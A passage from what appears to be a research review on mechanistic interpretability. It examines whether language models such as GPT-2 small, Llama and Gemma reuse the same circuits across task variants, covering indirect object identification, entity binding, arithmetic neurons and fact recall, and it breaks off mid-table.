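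These results are compatible with the finding by Nainani and colleagues that GPT-2 small reuses all 26 heads when a prompt repeats extra names. They measured overlap in heads and edges, and a head can stay in the circuit while the signals it receives change. When Franco and colleagues clustered their circuits by components alone or by edges alone, the templates generally separated less clearly than when the clustering included directions. Nainani and colleagues also compared prompts with different numbers of repeated names rather than different name orders. The heads are a fairly stable part of the circuit, so a study that counts only heads will tend to find that prompts share a mechanism.

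### Changing only the names

The 100 prompts for each wording and name order differ in the names, places and objects that fill the slots. In GPT-2 small, these differences did not move prompts between the two main clusters, which split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160M, the clusters mostly matched the wording, so the words in the slots seem to matter less than the wording there.

In most templates, the effect of names can't be separated from that of places and objects, but two of the 15 templates have neither. One reads "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to". Within each name order, the 100 prompts from this template differ only in their names. Because the split in GPT-2 small is clean, we can infer that no choice of names in these prompts outweighed the effect of name order. Smaller effects are possible, since circuits can differ within a cluster. Names may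 also matter more in Gemma-2 2B, where neither name order nor wording explains the clusters.

The model could use yet another mechanism on prompts it gets wrong. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, while Zhang and colleagues found that the object in the sentence contributed to many of GPT-2 small's mistakes. A name or object that usually has little influence may matter when the model chooses the wrong person.

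### The same task in four languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly every token but keeps the rule for finding the indirect object. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders in each language. They traced these prompts in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a model trained on many languages.

Both models used mostly the same heads and MLP blocks in all four languages, but the signals were partly specific to each language. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so an English ABBA prompt tended to have more in common with a French ABBA prompt than with an English BABA one. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language and not by name order, which fits the model's lack of a sharp split by name order in English.

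Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, which suggests that related languages share more signals. To test this, Franco and colleagues compared the average distance between circuits with published measures of how far apart the languages are. The correlation with differences in syntax was 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2 2B, and the correlation with distance in the language family tree was 0.88 and 0.84. But four languages make only six pairs, so one close pair such as Spanish and Portuguese can strongly affect the correlation. The names also changed with the language, so some signals that look specific to a language may be specific to its names. Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

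### What is lost when positions are merged

The indirect object occupies a different position in ABBA and BABA prompts, so a method that ignores position can miss part of what distinguishes them. Most automated methods ignore position because they add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt before deciding whether the edge belongs in the circuit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors this causes in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

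When researchers sum an edge's scores across tokens, scores of opposite sign can cancel out, as they can in an average over prompts. Summing can also overrate weak edges. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens totals 3 and outranks one that scores 2 at a single token.

To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings made the same way from different prompt samples differed by only 3.9%, so most of the gap is not sampling noise. A similar test for edges whose weak scores add up across positions found a 17.5% difference, compared with 3.6% between prompt samples.

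Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each component as a separate node at each token and scores the edges between components at the same token. It also scores edges between tokens, which run through an attention head's query, key or value (the content the head copies). On IOI, in both GPT-2 small and the much larger Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits matched the model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token.

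Prompts of different lengths are also hard to compare by token position, because the fifth token in one may be unrelated to the fifth token in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labeled spans such as "subject" that every prompt contains. Either a person or a language model can write the schema. For GPT-2 small on IOI, human-written and model-written schemas gave about equally faithful circuits. For Llama-3-8B, the model-written schema did slightly better than the human one, which had been designed for GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues take this as a reason to fit the schema to the model being studied as well as to the task.

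A schema also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. If it labels one span as the indirect object and another as the subject's first mention, ABBA and BABA prompts can't share it, and researchers have to find a circuit for each order. Labeling the spans "first name" and "second name" would fit both orders, but each label would then cover the indirect object in half the prompts and the subject in the other half, so the effects of edges that help in one order and hurt in the other could cancel out again.

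## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain the others?

If a model handles two versions of a task the same way, a circuit found on one version should reproduce the model's behaviour on the other. Rai and colleagues tested this on four tasks, including indirect object identification, and found that usually only one of the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on the other version. They also showed why we can't tell whether the model handles both versions the same way by measuring a circuit's faithfulness on its own dataset.

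### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues first combined tasks that have little in common, including addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model has to match each item to its label. For example, given "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C", it should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine".

They used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first came from 600 addition prompts, the second from 600 entity binding prompts, and the third from 300 of each. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

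| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. But the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, because it is largely a combination of the two. About 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A model of this size has roughly a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them can contain more than one mechanism.

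The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. The circuit from the even mixture never scored below 0.46 on either task. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, they mixed IOI prompts with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Once IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone.

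This does not always happen. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Still, the EAP-IG results confirm that a highly faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms in real models, as in the invented three-edge example. To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts with a method called DCD-Cluster before looking for circuits.

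### Moving circuits between 32 variants

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants: seven of IOI, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion. The IOI variants include the two name orders, a passive version, and versions with three people, an extra sentence about Mary, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. The entity binding variants change the number of boxes, the queried box, the punctuation or the labels. The addition variants have two or three numbers, or put the sum into words.

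For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then compared pairs of variants that differ in one respect. To test whether the circuit for variant A transfers to variant B, they calculated

shortfall = f(C_B, B) − f(C_A, B)

Here f(C_A, B) is the faithfulness of A's circuit on B's test prompts, and f(C_B, B) is the faithfulness of B's own circuit on the same prompts.

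A small shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant by bootstrapping. They drew two random samples of the variant's test prompts, with replacement, and measured how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded both variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056, and the highest was 0.219. They excluded one further pair because its floor was above 1.

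That left 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Not every model was accurate enough for every task, and only Llama did addition.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

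The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for three quarters of the pairs. For the other three tasks combined, 15 pairs transferred in both directions, 16 in one direction and four in neither.

How much the version matters depends on the task. Sequence completion circuits always transferred. Two addition pairs transferred in only one direction, but their shortfalls were at most 0.03 and counted as failures only because the noise floors for addition were so low. So rewording a sum or adding a third number made little difference to whether a circuit worked. These variants did not test whether the particular numbers matter.

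In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other. These pairs are the strongest evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

| Model | Variant A | Variant B | Shortfall of A's circuit on B | Shortfall of B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names | IOI with letters | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Llama | IOI with names | IOI with letters | 0.14 | 0.10 |
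| Qwen | IOI with names | IOI with letters | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Llama | IOI with three people | IOI with an extra sentence | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Llama | First of eight boxes | Eighth box | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Third of eight boxes | Eighth box | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Qwen | Fourth of eight boxes | Eighth box | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Replacing names with letters caused a two-way failure in all three models, which makes it the most consistent result. The letters may not be the only cause, because this variant also puts the word "Person" before each letter, so the prompt ends in "Person" rather than "to".

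Some of the other failures are marginal. The circuit for the eighth box missed the target on the fourth box by 0.06, barely more than the noise floor. That floor accounts for chance in the test prompts but not in which edges the method selects. When Rai and colleagues found circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts, the circuits had a Jaccard overlap of just 0.58. The overlap for the seven failed pairs was lower, between 0.30 and 0.48.

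But a circuit can transfer even when overlap is low. The circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers had an overlap of just 0.36, yet both scored 0.93 for faithfulness on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums. If Rai and colleagues had only compared edges, they would have rated these two circuits as less similar than most of the pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's task.

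### What one-way transfer can mean

Nearly two thirds of the pairs transferred in one direction only. Rai and colleagues suggest this may be because one variant's mechanism includes everything the other needs, or because the two variants have different mechanisms that partly overlap.

IOI with three people seems to fit the first explanation. In Llama, the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. On three-person prompts, the two-person circuit scored only 0.57, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98. The model may need extra steps to deal with a third person, and including them in the circuit does no harm when there are only two.

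A third possibility is that one of the circuits is poor. The Qwen circuit for lists of three boxes had a faithfulness of just 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for lists of two, four, five, six, seven and eight boxes scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the three-box prompts. Comparing the poor circuit with each of the other six gives six one-way transfers, but these are better evidence about that circuit than about how Qwen handles three boxes.

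The results for name order in GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. The ABBA circuit scored 0.59 on ABBA prompts and only slightly lower, 0.52, on BABA prompts. This still counted as a failure because the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as high as the ABBA circuit. The per-prompt circuits that Franco and colleagues traced are better evidence that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently.

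The 86 one-way transfers therefore show that researchers can't assume a circuit will work on another version of its task, although the model did not necessarily switch mechanisms in each of those cases.

### Three ways to look up an item in a list

Some of the largest shortfalls occurred when the question was about a different position in the list. With eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for the first box scored 0.80 on its own prompts and between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh boxes. On the eighth box it scored only 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit, however, did well on the first box, scoring 1.22. (The study's text gives the first box's circuit a score of 0.93 on its own prompts, but the full results show 0.80.)

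Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give a reason to expect position to matter. They found that language models look up paired items in three ways, and that the balance between them changes along the list. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. It could use

- a positional mechanism, which finds Tim's place in the list and retrieves the item from the fourth pair
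- a lexical mechanism, which looks for the pair that contains "Tim"
- a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

All three mechanisms give the right answer, so ordinary prompts can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They ran the model on this prompt and saved the residual stream at the final token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. They then patched it into the run on the first prompt.

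| What the patched information specifies | Item it leads to in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The second pair | Jam |
| The pair containing Ann | Ale |
| The word "pie" | Pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea". Each outcome points to a different mechanism.

"Pie" is also the answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer rather than a pointer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not occur in the first. When they patched at the same layer, the model didn't answer "cod". We would expect this if the patch contained a pointer, since the first prompt had no "cod" for it to point to. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model answered "cod".

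The main test covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and used lists of 20 groups. In Gemma-2 2B, the positional mechanism was almost entirely responsible for the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the positional signal was too blurred to pick out one group, and many answers came from groups near the right one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for this by pointing to exact items.

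The balance also depends on which item the question asks for. Because a model processes text from left to right, it can store information about Tim at "tea", but not information about tea at "Tim". The model can therefore use the lexical mechanism to answer "What does Tim love?", but it needs the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

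Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each favour a single item. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with position in the list.

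This formula was fitted to Gemma-2 2B's answers after patching, then tested on combinations of p, l and r left out of the fitting. Its predicted probabilities scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. When the question asked for the first item in a group, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term made almost no difference. For the last item, the lexical term mattered more.

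So a model can use several mechanisms at once and rely on each to a different degree from prompt to prompt. This could explain why so many entity binding circuits transferred in only one direction. A circuit found where two mechanisms matter should also work where only one of them does, but not the reverse. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The three mechanisms don't fully explain the results of the transfer test, though. If the model relies on position at both ends of a list, the circuits for the first and eighth boxes should be similar. In Qwen they overlapped by 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring boxes. The model may use different components to mark the beginning and the end, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, so their results don't show which heads are involved. They also used lists much longer than eight boxes.

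### Two groups of sentence templates

Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts rather than for whole variants. They used CEAP, a modified form of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step. They applied it to 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular verb after "The book on the table") and greater-than, where the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45.

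In both models, the circuits varied with the template on all three tasks. For greater-than, the templates seem to differ only in the tens digit of the first year, so the variation may have more to do with numbers than with wording. The split was clearest for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between the groups.

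Wu and colleagues also ran the circuit from one prompt on another. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", where the next verb should agree with "parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms a total probability 0.120 higher than the wrong ones. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.224, so the wrong forms were more probable. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, with a difference of 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full model.

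Wu and colleagues interpret the negative result as the circuit having the opposite of its intended effect, but it could also mean that the circuit had no effect. The edges outside the circuit carried values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", so an empty circuit would probably favour the wrong form too. The published figures for this pair don't include the result for an empty circuit, so we can't tell how much the circuit contributed. Under either interpretation, the circuit worked on the first prompt but not on the second.

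Wu and colleagues argue that because a task can have endless templates, finding one circuit that covers them all "may be an unattainable goal". The evidence does not support the stronger claim, made in the abstract in the conference listing, that it is impossible. An unlimited number of templates could still share a small number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues' 30 templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two main groups. The addition results also show that circuits with fairly low overlap can work equally well on each other's prompts, although the overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups was much lower.

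Models trained with most of their weights set to zero tend to have smaller circuits, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether such a model would reuse one circuit for every template. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one of similar performance on two Python tasks. When the task was to choose the right closing quotation mark, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the task involving "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Making the weights even sparser increased the overlap between templates, but also the overlap between unrelated tasks.

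### Heads that name the task

There is also evidence that very different prompts share important components. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instruction prompts, which describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is"), with example prompts, which leave the model to infer the same task from examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:").

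Yang and colleagues translated the output of each attention head into the words it most favoured. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, favoured words that describe the task rather than the answer. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured "cities" for both kinds of prompt about capitals, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. Across 17 tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of these heads.

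To test whether the heads do the same job in both cases, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts of one kind and patched the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the outputs came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

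The heads also help explain why some wordings work better than others. They were more active on prompts the model answered correctly, and boosting them corrected some of its mistakes. In one case, the model had to infer from examples that it should name a product's maker, but one example paired a missile with North Korea, which could be either its maker or its country. The model then answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for naming a country.

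However, the 73% figure covers only lexical task heads. A head counted as one if its ten most favoured words included a word from a prepared list on at least 10% of prompts, so the comparison leaves out heads that represent the task in another form. Yang and colleagues note that another set of heads, which produce what earlier researchers called function vectors, mostly differs between instructions and examples. Lexical task heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

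Their results suggest another reason why a circuit might not transfer. If a head is active on both versions of a task but weaker on one, its edges could score below the cutoff for that version, and the circuit found on that version would leave the head out even though the model uses it.

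## Does a model add every pair of numbers in the same way?

Rai and colleagues averaged each of their addition circuits over hundreds of sums, so their transfer tests don't show whether a model adds 42 and 222 the same way it adds 142 and 222. Studies of individual neurons suggest that the same heads and MLP blocks handle both sums, but that some of the active neurons inside those blocks differ. Researchers disagree about whether the neurons follow one rule or many.

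### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older models with six to seven billion parameters, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer one token long. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

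In Llama3-8B, the addition circuit needs only six attention heads. Three of these also serve the other operations. One copies the first operand to the final token, one copies the operator, and one copies the second operand. The MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. This circuit of heads and whole MLP blocks has a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition.

Few of the neurons inside those later blocks matter. The circuit remained highly faithful when Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average values. They then plotted how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of operands. Most followed a simple pattern, which they call a heuristic. A neuron might respond to

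- a range, such as results between 150 and 180
- a remainder, such as operands that leave 2 when divided by 5
- a digit pattern, such as results that end in 64
- two equal operands.

The researchers matched neurons to heuristics automatically. For a heuristic that fits 1,000 prompts, for example, they took the 1,000 prompts that activated a neuron most and counted the neuron as implementing the heuristic if at least 600 of them fit it. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons implement at least one heuristic. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they drew up the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and each neuron had many chances to match. Removing neurons gives better evidence.

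### One sum, neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues describe four randomly chosen addition neurons in Llama3-8B. According to the neurons' labels, all four should respond to 42 + 222. The table also shows what should happen when the first operand changes to 142.

| Neuron | Responds when | 42 + 222 = 264 | 142 + 222 = 364 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, neuron 10226 | An operand is below about 100 | Active | Drops out |
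| Layer 17, neuron 1463 | An operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 | Active | Active |
| Layer 31, neuron 9208 | The sum is between about 240 and 300 | Active | Drops out |
| Layer 31, neuron 2919 | The sum has 6 as its tens digit, especially if it ends in 64 | Active | Active |

These are predictions from the labels, not measurements of the two sums, and a neuron doesn't always respond when its label says it should.

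For 42 + 222, the attention heads first copy both operands and the plus sign to the final token. The neurons in layers 16 and 17 respond to the operands and probably pass this information to later layers rather than directly raising the logit of the right answer. In layer 31, neuron 9208 raises the logits of numbers in and around the 250s, and neuron 2919 raises those of numbers ending in 63 or 64.

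Suppose each neuron adds one point to every answer it favours, and a third, invented neuron favours even numbers. 264 gets three points because it is in the right range, has the right ending and is even, while 250, 263 and 364 each get two. The model therefore answers 264, although no single neuron favours only that number.

When the first operand is 142, neuron 9208 is inactive, and 164, 264 and 364 tie with two points each. A different neuron, which promotes sums near 364, has to break the tie. Changing the first operand from 42 to 35 instead gives a sum of 257, so neuron 9208 stays active and neuron 2919 becomes inactive.

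### Removing neurons

If this account is right, removing a heuristic should mainly harm the calculations that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that fit, and generally fell less on the others. The model still got most prompts right, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

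They also started from individual prompts, listing the heuristics each one fitted and removing some of the neurons for all of those heuristics at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics the prompt didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So neurons that are vital to one calculation can matter little to another. Llama3-70B, the largest model of known size in any of these studies, gave similar results to Llama3-8B.

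The same neurons may also explain some of the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of relevant neurons doesn't explain the errors. But the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker on these prompts. The difference was small, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

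### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three models, the residual stream at a number's token is well described by a line and four circles, which together they call a helix. For a number a, the helix is built from

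a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the period, the number of steps it takes to go once around a circle. Each step is a turn of 360/T degrees, so a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

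The smaller circle is useful alongside the larger one because neighbouring numbers on the larger circle are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours on the smaller circle are 36° apart, so an error of the same size is less likely to change the last digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first operand and patched in the helix for the original operand. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the whole residual stream. Patching in a polynomial curve fitted to the same data raised it by only 3.09. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

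The researchers could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices, the central step in their account. They also accept that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses. The helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than of the other two models.

### An approximate size and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found what looks like a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used attribution graphs, each of which maps how the model's learned features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. On "36+59", they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other looks up the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. If the estimate is accurate to within four or five, the only possible answer is 95.

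The lookup feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses part of the same mechanism for this citation as for a bare sum.

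How often Haiku adds this way is unknown. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which more interpretable features replace the original neurons. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They claim only that their examples prove a mechanism exists in certain contexts.

### One mechanism or several?

The three accounts may describe much the same computation at different levels. A neuron that reads the circle with period 5 responds to remainders after division by 5, so it looks like a remainder heuristic. A neuron that reads the line or the largest circle responds to a range of numbers. The two paths in Haiku could correspond to long and short periods, although nobody has shown this in that model.

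The best evidence for a connection comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, with each group computing the sum for one period. The model uses these neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the patch revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

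Goodfire, the company behind the study, works through 6 + 8 in a companion article, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The neurons for periods 2, 5 and 10 compute remainders of 0, 4 and 4. The correct answer, 14, has these remainders, but so do 4, 24 and 34, so the model needs longer periods to determine the size of the answer. Goodfire says its account is incomplete because changing the model's answer required enlarging the circles to many times their natural size.

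A model uses one algorithm for all sums if a single formula predicts every neuron's activity from the two operands, even when different sums activate different neurons, but more than one if some sums depend on neurons that don't fit the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to testing this in GPT-J. They approximated the input to each important neuron as a combination of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, then ran the model with these approximations in place of the real values. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

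The missing quarter could come from imprecise approximations or a separate mechanism, and an average doesn't show which. A better test would fit the formula on some sums, apply it to others, and record which ones the model then gets wrong. Errors scattered across all kinds of sums would suggest a poor fit. If the errors were concentrated in one kind, such as sums of two equal numbers, the model probably handles those sums in another way.

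A circuit made of heads and whole MLP blocks would show none of this variation, because two sums can use the same heads and blocks but rely on different neurons within those blocks. A head that copies the first operand does so whether the operand is 42 or 142. Each MLP block in Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons, and the block belongs in the circuit as long as some of them matter for the sum.

### Word problems, code and longer numbers

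In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, the same calculations as bare arithmetic, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons for each format and selected those common to all three. For addition and subtraction, the models kept nearly all of their performance when the researchers set the other neurons in the later MLP blocks to average values. Performance dropped rapidly when they removed the shared neurons.

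Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that the model got right as code or a word problem but wrong as a bare calculation. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the copied neurons include those in the last layers, where the successful run already contains the right answer. Copying them may have just inserted that answer, which wouldn't explain what went wrong in the failed run.

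The shared neurons don't always respond to the same things either. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons matched the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the figure was between 20% and 25% for the other operations.

Naganna and colleagues left the attention heads intact, so they did not test whether the model always brings the operands to the final token in the same way. They cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found a small set of attention connections that brings the operands there for direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. Changing the numbers seems to change which neurons are active without affecting the heads. Changing the format may alter the route through the heads, even though many of the later neurons stay the same.

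All the main results above come from calculations with one-token answers. With longer numbers, a model must also carry from one part of the answer to the next. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that models tend to be off by one in ten-digit sums because noise disturbs an internal signal for the carry. How a model splits numbers into tokens can also affect which method it learns. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on addition from scratch had to learn circular representations when the answer took several tokens. When the answer fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and the representations depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Two models can therefore represent the numbers in the same short sums differently, even if each is consistent from one sum to the next.

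## Does a model recall every fact in the same way?

A model can recall a fact much as it adds two numbers, by combining partial clues that each favour several answers. Researchers have found the same few kinds of clue across many types of fact, although their relative importance varies. Some types of fact may need a different mechanism, and copying also plays a part when the prompt itself states an answer.

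### Four contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The Colosseum is the subject, "is in the country of" is the relation, and the model has to supply "Italy". They hand-wrote roughly a hundred prompts covering ten relations, and mainly used Pythia-2.8B. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens, and it usually came first.

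Meng and colleagues had already found that early MLP blocks gather many facts about a subject at its last token, before the model has read which fact the prompt asks for. Chughtai and colleagues wanted to know how the model gets from there to the right answer. They used direct logit attribution, which converts a component's output into the amount it adds to each token's logit. They then split this amount by source, because an attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to:

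contribution to answer t = Σₖ aₖ · cₖ(t)

Here aₖ is the head's attention weight on token k, and cₖ(t) is how much the head would add to the logit of t if it attended only to token k. The terms for "The Colosseum" sum to the head's contribution from the subject, and the terms for "is in the country of" sum to its contribution from the relation.

They found four kinds of contribution, all acting at the final token:

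- Subject heads contribute at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. They raise things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads do the reverse, and raise countries in general.
- Mixed heads fall between these limits and do both.
- MLP blocks mostly raise countries in general, without favouring the right one.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%, excluding a few components that lowered the logit.

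The outputs of relation heads depend little on the subject. For the sport relation, Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete into a prompt about another, and the model did no worse on average. Subject heads often produce similar outputs whatever the relation. For example, one raises the logit for "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

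### The Colosseum's country and its city

The competition can be close. The table gives the amounts that two mixed heads add to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" for a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in. The totals differ slightly from the sums because other tokens also contribute.

| Head and answer | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.22, "Italy" | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
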